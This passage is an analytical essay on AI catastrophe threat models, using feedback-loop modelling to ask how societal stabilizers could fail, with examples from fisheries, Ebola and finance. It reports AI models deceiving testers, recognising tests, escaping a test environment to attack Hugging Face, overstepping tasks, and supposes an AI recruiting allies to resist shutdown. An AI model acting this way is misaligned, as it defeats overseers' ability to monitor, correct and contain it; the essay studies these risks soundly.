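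In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and AI-assisted surveillance is everywhere. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and politics and corporate resistance have kept a universal basic income from working. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, disinformation hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

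A small model makes the idea more precise. (It isn't Kasirzadeh's, and the numbers are invented.) Let D be the damage to society's institutions, on a scale where 100 means they can no longer repair anything. New harms add h points a year. If institutions repair 20% of the existing damage each year, then

dD/dt = h − 0.2D

and the damage settles at 5h. Repair is a balancing loop here, and it keeps up because more damage brings more repair. Now let damage also wear down the ability to repair:

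dD/dt = h − 0.2D(1 − D/100)

Repair now peaks at 5 points a year, when D is 50, and declines as D rises further. If new harms exceed 5 points a year, the damage never settles. Below that rate, it settles unless a large enough shock pushes it past a second level, beyond which repair can't keep up with new harms.

| New harm per year | Damage settles at | Sudden shock needed for collapse |
|---|---|---|
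| 2 | 11 | 77 |
| 4 | 28 | 45 |
| 4.9 | 43 | 14 |
| More than 5 | Never settles | None |

Between the second and third rows, yearly harm rises by less than a quarter, but the size of the shock needed to cause collapse falls by more than two thirds. A society in the third row could look stable for years and then collapse after a crisis it would once have survived.

The accumulative story can allow for stabilizers, but it requires that damage weaken them. Damage won't necessarily do so, because countries often create new agencies and pass new laws after a disaster, and their ability to repair then grows with the damage, at least for a while.

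*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives reasons to expect institutions and public resistance to weaken. In its model, separate harms interact to do more damage than they would individually, mainly because some reduce society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, and repeated emergencies use up money and attention. Rich people can buy protection from many harms, so the people with the most power to act may have the least reason to. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

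Bales is unusually open about what he leaves out. He notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms, and that AI might make governments more capable. He sets both possibilities aside to explore how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA studies how a mission could fail. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

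### Jedlička's missing mechanisms

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing feedback "exclusively [in] the form of positive feedback", or reinforcing loops. He names several social mechanisms that could change the path.

People act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if a company lays people off because of its own bad decisions but the public blames AI, the political effect is the same as if AI had caused the layoffs. Fear of a future AI could therefore provoke a reaction long before that AI exists. Jedlička calls such a reaction a "social singularity" and notes that a prediction of runaway AI could become a self-defeating prophecy.

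Beliefs matter more once people organise. Jedlička's historical examples of resistance are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–12, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. His recent examples include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He adds that the people AI displaces are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than earlier workers did. But he expects people whose jobs and fortunes depend on AI to organise against this resistance.

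Countries will differ too. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government can control both deployment and public debate. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. Early choices can also last. Britain settled a dispute over railway track width by law in 1846, and decisions about who may use AI for what could be just as hard to reverse.

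The last mechanism is psychological. According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom become motivated to win it back. An AI system that supervises or nags them could provoke that response. But people also grow attached to machines. Jedlička cites a study in which young children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak.

Most of these mechanisms can work in either direction:

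| Mechanism | How it could slow the loss of control | How it could speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People blame AI for their troubles and demand limits | People decide that AI rule is inevitable and stop objecting |
| Mobilisation | Unions, voters and protesters win restrictions | People who live off AI organise to defend it |
| National differences | Some countries keep people in charge, and others copy them | Countries that hold back lose power to those that don't |
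| Decisions that are hard to reverse | Human oversight becomes the standard | Dependence on AI becomes the standard |
| Psychology | People resist systems that restrict them | People become attached to AI companions and side with them |

Jedlička acknowledges these two-sided effects and says he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios. He also doesn't estimate how strong or fast any of them would be. His historical cases show that people resist new machines, but not that resistance works. He says the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived and that British industry went on mechanising.

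### What the two scenarios do include

The word "exclusively" is wrong for both texts. Kulveit and colleagues spend much of their paper on stabilizers, including strikes, boycotts, elections, protests, soldiers' disobedience and revolution, and explain why each could lose its force. They expect, for example, "human labor and unions losing leverage because of the presence of AI alternatives". More generally, they warn that "existing feedback mechanisms that encourage human influence and flourishing will begin to break down".

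They also answer the objection that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check, arguing that influence between these systems can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. They propose countermeasures such as taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight, though they expect limits on AI's influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps". Even the story of Sydney includes a correction, because AI companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent that behaviour.

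Kasirzadeh also mentions resistance, but as part of a reinforcing loop. In her account of surveillance, "citizens resist these measures, leading to more intensive surveillance and control". She notes that the zigzags in her diagram of accumulating risk stand for possible local recoveries. She writes that society's capacity to correct itself diminishes as damage builds up, and one of her open questions is how to detect the point where "negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process".

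It is fairer to say that neither text follows a fight over AI from beginning to end. People have a great deal of leverage today, and both scenarios pass quickly over the years in which they could use it. Kulveit and colleagues deal with revolt in a few sentences, suggesting that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. That might be true of a fully automated state, but workers, voters and soldiers could still object while the state was being automated.

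Other work on AI risk often covers social responses even less. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI existential risk and examined, among other things, whether they discussed the material, institutional, economic and social conditions behind each imagined future. They found that almost none did so properly. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. The few exceptions include a paper on physical limits to AI progress and another on the power of large technology companies.

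That supports Jedlička's general complaint, but Bareis and colleagues didn't count how many papers considered public resistance or new laws. They are also sharp critics of this literature, and what they count as proper discussion is partly a matter of taste. Their search dates from September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, and it excluded the blogs and reports where much of the debate takes place.

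Some of the work that does treat AI as part of society has a similar gap. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides the structural risks of AI into three categories, one of which is "deleterious feedback loops", but has no matching category for loops that would slow the harm.

### Resistance can make things worse

Putting public resistance back into a scenario doesn't necessarily make the scenario safer. Jedlička expects conflict, possibly violent, between people who depend on AI and people who have lost out because of it. A revolt could turn against AI companies and researchers. It could also fail and leave the existing order stronger for decades. He warns against assuming that societies that corrected themselves in the past will do so again when AI may be cleverer than they are.

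The Windows on Theory blog essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, whose author has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, tells a story in which sensible-looking responses lead to disaster. People blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies save it for their richest customers and inequality gets worse. After a terrorist attack that used AI, the US government panics and keeps all new models from the public. The best systems are then available only to AI companies and the security services. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

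In this story, opposition slows construction but worsens inequality, and the ban keeps dangerous models away from terrorists but worsens distrust between countries. An auditor who adds a stabilizer to one danger therefore has to check how it affects the others.

Payments to people who lose their jobs would weaken the spiral of layoffs and falling demand, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same payments would make citizens dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. A parliament could reduce this problem by making the payments a legal right that no minister can withdraw, but citizens would still need some way to enforce that right.

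### If rulers no longer need people

The best defence of the gradual scenarios is that strikes, taxes and votes restrain the powerful largely because the powerful need people. If AI takes over people's work, the change that creates the danger also removes this restraint. In that case, past successes are not enough to show that resistance would work again, because the people who resisted were still needed.

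The Hollywood writers' strike fits this account. The writers stopped work for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. They won partly because studios couldn't yet get good enough scripts from other people or from AI. If AI had been able to write excellent scripts, the strike might have lasted much longer and won nothing.

Workers can keep bargaining power even after AI has taken over most jobs. Suppose AI does 95% of the work at a port, and the rest needs human crane mechanics. If the mechanics strike, the port stops. People could have similar power over AI research for as long as its pace is limited by tasks that AI can't do. But an owner who expects a strike has a strong reason to automate the remaining jobs next.

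Votes are harder to judge as a balancing feedback. Pensioners can't strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. Windows on Theory argues that a permanent underclass couldn't last in a democracy, since a government would have to respond if AI hurt most voters. This assumes that democracy survives, and the essay gives reasons to worry that it might not. AI systems doing officials' jobs wouldn't leak documents, report wrongdoing or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. Legislatures and courts have also been slower to adopt AI than the executive they are supposed to check.

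Norway is a partial counterexample to the pattern of rentier states. It grew rich on oil from the 1970s and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when the money arrived. If that is the reason, laws and habits that countries establish before AI takes over much of the work could last. However, Norway still needs its workers and taxes them heavily, so it can't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

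Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. These would track how much societies use AI. They wouldn't show whether people had lost control, because a manager who lets AI choose suppliers may still be able to overrule it. More direct evidence would come from cases in which people try to use their influence:

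- Do strikes win less often in jobs that AI can do than in jobs it can't?
- Does the share of government revenue that comes from wages fall, and do governments become less responsive where it falls most?
- When most voters and the largest AI companies disagree about a law, how often do the voters get their way?
- Can an organisation still switch off an AI system after the public objects, and how much does it cost?

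If strikes and votes remained effective as AI took over more work, the case for gradual disempowerment would be much weaker. The case would be stronger if they lost effectiveness mainly in the most automated industries and countries. A decline everywhere would be harder to interpret, since unions and democracies can weaken for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Responses in 2026

The quickest response of the year came from a company, OpenAI. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety,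 according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

This is a balancing loop, because worse behaviour in tests led to less deployment, and it acted before any customer could use the model. It had little effect on the pace of releases, and OpenAI brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision also concerned a model that disobeyed, but gradual disempowerment can happen even with obedient models.

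The US Federal Trade Commission began its consumer-protection investigation in the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Anthropic said the investigation could force changes in how it designs its models, but so far the visible results are demands for documents and testimony. The agency didn't have to wait for a new law because it is using its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices, but those powers aren't designed to protect citizens' influence over the state.

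Britain's proposal comes closest to the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He was responding to an expected harm, the possibility that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure and independent checks during its presidency of the G20 in 2027, so the proposal has changed nothing yet. It may even delay a domestic law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before the AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September.

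Opposition to data centres has a more local trigger, such as higher electricity bills, noise or the use of water:

- data centres → (+) local costs → (+) opposition → (−) new data centres

Local opposition can act quickly where a council has to approve each project, but a company can often build somewhere else. National politics could have a wider effect. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that when AI shares fell sharply in November, investors were worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction. This suggests that investors took the opposition seriously, but it doesn't show that construction had slowed.

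A September lawsuit shows how litigation can obstruct another stabilizer, a voluntary slowdown by AI companies. After leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that this support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

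Antitrust law keeps large companies from colluding against their customers, and so limits the kind of corporate power that drives the first loop in *Gradual Disempowerment*. But a company that slows down alone may lose business to its competitors, so a voluntary slowdown needs cooperation that could violate antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work didn't need to wait for one. A government could avoid the conflict by setting the same limits for every company, since competitors would then not need an agreement with one another.

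## When balancing loops fail

A stabilizer that acts in the right direction can still fail to prevent a disaster. Besides being too weak, it can start too late, follow a misleading signal, run out of capacity, change direction, or face irreversible damage. All five of these other failures have happened in other fields and appear in arguments that AI could take over from humanity.

### Delay

A danger keeps growing while people prepare their response. If it doubles every T months and the response takes D months, it grows by a factor of

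2^(D/T)

With T at 6, the danger grows 16-fold during a 24-month delay and 1.4-fold during a 3-month delay. A response that would have been just strong enough at the start has to be 16 times as strong after 24 months. Halving that delay to 12 months reduces the growth to 4-fold.

In 1940 France lost a campaign partly because its commanders misjudged a delay by a few days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than 20 years, uses the example in an essay on problems that allow only one try (Yudkowsky, 2026, *Irretrievability*). France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, but left a gap at the Ardennes forest. Its commanders expected a German army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, leaving time to send troops. German tanks reached the river Meuse beyond the forest on the third day and crossed it on the fourth. A commenter on *Irretrievability*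 points out that the French overestimated both how long the Germans would take and how quickly their own troops would arrive. France signed an armistice six weeks after the invasion began.

Delay can also stop a system from settling down, even when the balancing loop is strong. In the delayed logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN(t) × (1 − N(t − τ)/K)

τ is the delay in the brake. Near the carrying capacity, K, let n be the small gap between N and K. The equation then simplifies to

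dn/dt = −r × n(t − τ)

so every gap produces a push in the opposite direction, but late. To find the longest delay the system can tolerate, look for a swing that neither grows nor dies out. Putting n = sin(ωt) into the equation gives

ω cos(ωt) = −r sin(ωt − ωτ)

The two sides match when ωτ = π/2 and ω = r. The limit is therefore

rτ = π/2, or about 1.57

as *Consensus-Breaking Global Hopf Bifurcation in Memory-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also derives. Below the limit, the stock eventually returns to K. Above it, the slightest disturbance grows into swings that never stop.

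At the limit, the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. When the stock rises past K, the correction is still responding to the lowest point of the cycle, so the stock is growing fastest just when it should stop growing.

Since r is 0.69 divided by the doubling time, the limit equals about 2.3 doubling times. For a stock that doubles every six months while it is small, the limit is between 13 and 14 months, so the 3-month delay is well within it and the 24-month delay is far beyond it.

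The biologist Robert May fitted this equation to laboratory populations of blowflies that kept rising and crashing, according to *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019). But the same paper describes other delayed logistic equations that don't behave this way, so 1.57 isn't a universal limit. Swings also last only if the stock survives the overshoot, whereas in World3 late responses end in collapse.

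### False signals

Canada used a sensible balancing loop to manage the northern cod off Newfoundland:

- cod stock → (+) estimated stock → (+) permitted catch → (−) cod stock

The estimates of the cod stock relied partly on how much fish trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing. That measure is reliable only if it falls as the fish become scarcer, and in part of the cod's range it didn't.

*Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries*, by Rose and Kulka, describes how catch rates increased as the cod declined. In the Bonavista corridor, the remaining fish stayed in dense patches, and the boats followed them. Between 1990 and 1993, catch rates there depended on how crowded each patch was, while the total area of the dense patches shrank with the stock. If the patches lose nine tenths of their area but stay just as crowded, nine tenths of their fish are gone, yet a trawler still fills its net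 just as fast. Farther north, where the cod didn't gather in this way, catch rates fell along with the stock.

Research surveys show the same pattern. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (Hutchings, 1996) reports that the share of survey hauls with less than 100 kg of cod rose from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992. Hauls of more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992 and then disappeared. Anyone who watched only the best fishing grounds would have seen little change until 1992.

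Inshore catch rates were a better signal, because inshore fishermen used traps and nets fixed in one place and couldn't follow the cod. According to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* (Hutchings and Ferguson, 2000), between 1980 and 1991 these fishermen reported that catch rates had fallen by 40% for traps and 75% for gillnets, even though they were using larger traps and finer mesh. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* also recounts a precedent from the 1970s, when an international commission overestimated the same stock and set its quotas too high.

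On 2 July 1992 the Canadian government banned commercial fishing for northern cod. *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium* (Schrank and Roy, 2013) reports that the first estimate of job losses, 9,000 fishermen and 10,000 fish plant workers, proved too low. The ban was meant to last two years but lasted 32. Biologists have disputed how much of the final decline was due to fishing and how much to changes in the sea, but a misleading estimate of the stock would have delayed the response either way.

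People can also know about a danger but lack the instrument that would warn them of it. A commenter on *Irretrievability* writes that at least two people had calculated the conditions under which a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode. The manuals told operators to avoid those conditions. But the control panel didn't display the key value, which came from a computer in another building.

### Saturation

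During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, treatment units slowed the spread by isolating patients:

- cases → (+) patients in isolation → (−) new infections → (+) cases

This loop works only while there are empty beds. In August 2014 Médecins Sans Frontières opened a 120-bed unit in Monrovia, Liberia's capital. By the end of the month, staff could open the gates for only 30 minutes each morning, to fill the beds of people who had died overnight. They sent the other patients away, and many went home and infected their families.

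A simple calculation shows why this is so dangerous. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a patient outside the unit infects 1.6 other people on average, and a patient inside infects nobody. The reproduction number is then

R = 1.6 × (1 − share of patients in beds)

| People sick at once | Share in the 120 beds | R |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 320 | 37.5% | 1.0 |
| 480 | 25% | 1.2 |

The epidemic shrinks and a growing share of patients get a bed if there are fewer than 320 patients, but the reverse happens above that number. The 120 beds can therefore end a small outbreak but not a large one. Once all the beds are full, the number in use can't rise with the number of cases, so the beds act as a fixed limit instead of a stabilizer.

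Building more beds is also a balancing loop, but a slow one. The US military built 11 treatment units in Liberia, and nine never received an Ebola patient because the epidemic had subsided by the time they were ready.

### Reversal

When the price of a bond falls, bargain hunters usually buy it, which supports the price:

- price → (−) purchases → (+) price

This is a balancing loop. But a fall in price can force owners who bought with borrowed money to sell:

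- price → (−) forced sales → (−) price

This loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. If enough owners are in debt, it outweighs the bargain hunters' buying, and a lower price leads to more selling.

Suppose a fund owns $100 worth of bonds, bought with $95 of borrowed money and $5 of its own. Its lenders let it hold bonds worth up to 20 times its own money. If the price falls by 1%, the bonds are worth $99 and the fund has only $4 of its own. It may now hold only $80 worth of bonds, so it has to sell $19 worth, or about 19% of its bonds.

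The loop gain depends on how far these sales push the price down. If selling 1% of the bonds lowers the price by 0.03%, the gain is 19 × 0.03, or 0.57, and the fall dies out. If it lowers the price by 0.06%, the gain is 1.14 and the fall grows. So the market can become unstable just because there are fewer buyers than usual.

Carlyle Capital, an investment fund, collapsed in this way in March 2008. It owned $21.7 billion of mortgage bonds but had only about $670 million of its own money, so a 1% fall in the bonds' price would wipe out nearly a third of its money. The bonds came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that investors expected the US government to support, and hardly anyone thought the bonds would default. When their price slipped, Carlyle Capital couldn't meet its lenders' demands for cash, and the lenders seized the bonds and began selling them. Many of the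 investors who might have bought them were also short of cash. In November the Federal Reserve, which can't run out of dollars, announced that it would buy up to $500 billion of mortgage bonds.

An auditor who had studied bond prices only in calm years would conclude that falling prices attract buyers. To find out whether this loop could reverse, the auditor has to ask what the people in it would be forced to do under extreme conditions.

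### Irreversibility

NASA's Viking 1 probe had been on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its engineers had planned for faults of this kind and could update its software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could no longer receive instructions, so nobody could correct the mistake. Yudkowsky uses the case to show that being able to make repairs doesn't help if the fault destroys the means of repair. (AI could do something similar in politics if it removed rulers' need for people, since strikes and votes are how people correct their rulers.)

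Whether a failure allows a second try depends on what it destroys. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. The fire killed three astronauts, but the people who could learn from it survived. NASA's engineers traced the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

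If a failure would be permanent, every attempt has to succeed. With a 5% chance of failure each time, the chance of getting through ten attempts is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But permanence alone is no reason for alarm. Carlsmith (2024) notes in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water would have no second chance if it contained poison. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely.

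### Why trial and error might not work for AI

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by finding out why it fails and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this can't work for superintelligent AI. They expect that an AI will at some point be able to defeat humanity if it tries. Every test before then involves an AI that would lose, and a capable AI might behave well for that reason. Yudkowsky compares such tests to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. The developers' methods would therefore have to work the first time under untested conditions, and nobody could correct them if they failed.

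He accepts that people learn from weaker systems but doubts they would learn enough. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. It still lost Mars Observer three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked into the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, which tests on Earth hadn't reproduced.

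Paul Christiano is more optimistic about learning from experiments, but he is worried too. He helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He means that AI systems would be in charge, and a person trying to stop them would have no more chance than a person trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk for the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%.

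These figures are personal judgements, so examining the reasons for them is more useful. Together, the two arguments include all five ways a stabilizer can fail.

Balancing loops can fail because they respond too late. Christiano describes a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. He thinks it may already be true that "our brakes are not good enough", as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If the danger doubled every month during such a period, a six-month delay would let it grow 64-fold. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that changes would come much faster than human institutions are designed to handle.

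A balancing loop can fail when the signals it relies on are false. According to Gibbs's report of Christiano's lectures, some models now recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Test results could then stay good while the danger grew, as catches did off Newfoundland.

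**Saturation.** People can check only so much of an AI's work, and some of it may be too difficult for them to judge. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared this to a five-year-old supervising an adult. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but Carlsmith points out that the checkers might be able to join a takeover.

A balancing loop can reverse when a warning that ought to slow AI development becomes a reason to continue it. Christiano worries that the United States could discover a serious danger only after the technology had reached an adversary. Each side might then be afraid to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies responding that the world urgently needs better AI for defence.

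**Irreversibility.** An AI could attack people's ability to correct it. Christiano suggests it could recruit human allies and create confusion about whether the AI, its developer or the government was to blame. A government that tried to shut the AI down might then face opposition from its own citizens.

### The reply that smaller failures come first

In 2022 Christiano himself gave a version of the reply to Yudkowsky, writing that people would "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers several chances to find and fix the problem.

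Carlsmith agrees that nobody could learn from a successful takeover, but developers might catch an AI attempting one and learn from that. People also sometimes succeed at something difficult on the first try, as NASA did with the Moon landing, because they have practised under similar enough conditions. So the disagreement is largely about how similar a weaker AI is to a superintelligent one.

Carlsmith also questions whether there must be a single decisive moment. If power stays spread across many people, organisations and AI systems, perhaps no AI will ever be able to take over alone. A group of AI systems might still take over by cooperating, and he thinks this would be harder to prevent, because people may need powerful AI to defend themselves against other powerful AI.

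AI systems could also push people out of power without a common plan, if each seized some power for itself. If one system escapes human control six months before another, people may have dealt with the first by the time the second escapes, but if they escape within days of each other, people have to deal with both at once. Carlsmith's argument therefore depends on delay as much as Christiano's does.

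The reply is stronger if AI stays near human level for several years, because people would have more evidence of the danger and could use the AI for safety research. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect this period to be short. They cite the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. But Go games are quick and have clear results, so a program can learn from millions of them. Many real tasks take longer and are harder to score.

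Forecasters disagree about how much time there is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%.

### What each side predicts

| | Yudkowsky and Soares | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller failures | Perhaps, but unclear ones from much weaker AI | Likely, including clumsy deception or failed takeovers |
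| People's response | Little, or something that backfires | They find the fault and fix it, if they have time |
| Fixes on more powerful AI | They fail, because conditions have changed too much | They can work, if the earlier tests were similar enough |

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect warnings to grow steadily with the danger. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. They also expect people to fail to act on clear warnings. After COVID-19, governments could have banned the riskiest experiments on viruses whether or not a laboratory had caused the pandemic, but such research largely continued. The ozone treaty is a counterexample, since governments acted on a warning before most of the harm occurred.

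Smaller failures did occur in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate harm was limited and that many people called the incident a warning shot. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its security tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people.

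AISI's response fits the optimistic prediction. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened limits on the agents' internet access, began monitoring the tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The repair took less than two months from when the incident was reported. A danger that doubles every six months would grow by about 26% at most in that time.

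But these changes made the tests more secure without changing how the agents were inclined to behave. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI companies retrain a model until bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Better containment helps with agents that people can still contain, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could control a superintelligent AI.

People also disagreed about what the Hugging Face incident meant, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. The journalist Eoin Higgins argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents and that they simply followed a logical path to an outside server (Higgins, 2026, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*). If he is right, the fault is easier to fix, but an AI that harms a real company whenever someone forgets a restriction is still dangerous.

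Developers could get more informative evidence by testing fixes made for one model on a much more capable one. The case for trial and error gets stronger if the fixes usually keep working, while Yudkowsky's doubts look better founded if every new model needs different ones. Even a long run of successes would leave some uncertainty, because none of those models could have taken over.

Christiano wants AI companies to stop training larger and smarter models now, until they have reliable ways to slow down later. He thinks a slowdown that starts after a breakthrough could fail because other countries might already have stolen the technology. But one objection in the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil is that if companies pause now, people still won't understand what is at stake.

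## How to write a threat model that states its stabilizers

Anyone who predicts an AI catastrophe, or predicts that there won't be one, relies on some guess about how people will respond to the danger. Other people can check that guess only if the author writes it down, which takes five steps:

1. Draw the reinforcing and balancing loops, with a sign on every link.
2. List what the model explains, what it takes as given and what it leaves out.
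3. For each stabilizer, record the signal it needs, who acts, the delay, the strength, the limit and what would disable it.
4. Remove each stabilizer, put it back, and see whether the conclusion changes.
5. Name observations that would show each stabilizer failing, and a date by which to look for them.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are established practice in system dynamics. The record in step 3 is a synthesis, with entries chosen to expose the five ways stabilizers fail. Step 5 applies to each stabilizer the ordinary scientific rule that anyone making a claim should say what evidence would count against it. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

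### Charting the boundary

Modellers carry out step 2 with a boundary chart, a table that lists what the model explains, what it takes as given and what it leaves out. In a chart of CitriniResearch's layoff scenario, layoffs and consumer spending would go under "explained", the falling price of AI under "given", and the money that customers save when other prices fall under "left out". Because the price of AI is listed as given, a reader could see that a chip shortage cannot raise it in this scenario.

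In 1980 Forrester and his MIT colleague Peter Senge published a set of tests for system dynamics models. Their boundary-adequacy test checks whether a model includes everything its purpose requires, and whether a wider boundary would change its behaviour or the policies it supports. A critic who thinks something is missing has to explain how it would affect the problem. Boyd did this for World2 when he added technology to the model and the collapse disappeared.

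The test works only for omissions that somebody thinks of. Martin and colleagues argue that no individual can see the whole causal structure of a social problem, so modellers should build their models with the people who fund, use and live with a system. In their example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the decisions of judges, defendants and families belong inside the model. Likewise, an auditor of a cyberattack forecast should talk to the people who install security updates.

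### Which loop is in charge?

A diagram with ten loops doesn't show which of them is driving events. *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) proposes a way to calculate this at every moment of a simulation. The method has been available in the commercial program Stella Architect since 2020, according to *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure* (2020).

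The calculation starts by scoring each link. Suppose z = 2x + y. If x rises from 5 to 7 and y rises from 4 to 5, z rises by 5, from 14 to 19. The change in x accounts for 4 of those 5 units, so the link from x scores 4/5 and the link from y scores 1/5. A loop's score is the product of its link scores, including their signs. Dividing that score by the sum of the absolute values of all the loops' scores gives the loop's share. A loop is dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change in all the stocks over the chosen period.

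In logistic growth, new growth is proportional to N × (K − N), where N is the stock and K is the carrying capacity. If N rises by a small amount n, the first factor adds (K − N) × n and the second subtracts N × n. The reinforcing loop's share is therefore (K − N)/K, and the balancing loop's share is N/K. The balancing loop is stronger once N exceeds K/2.

Schoenberg and colleagues get the same result for a product that spreads by word of mouth among a million people. After one year, about four people have the product and the balancing loop's score is 0.000, even though that loop will eventually stop the growth. It becomes dominant after about 9.6 years, when half the people have adopted the product.

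A stabilizer's low score early in a simulation does little to predict how strong it will be later, which seriously limits the score's use in an audit. Any loop with an inactive link scores zero, so an emergency law that nobody has yet had to use would look irrelevant. The auditor therefore has to check which loops are active today and also run the model until the danger is large.

### Barriers and controllers

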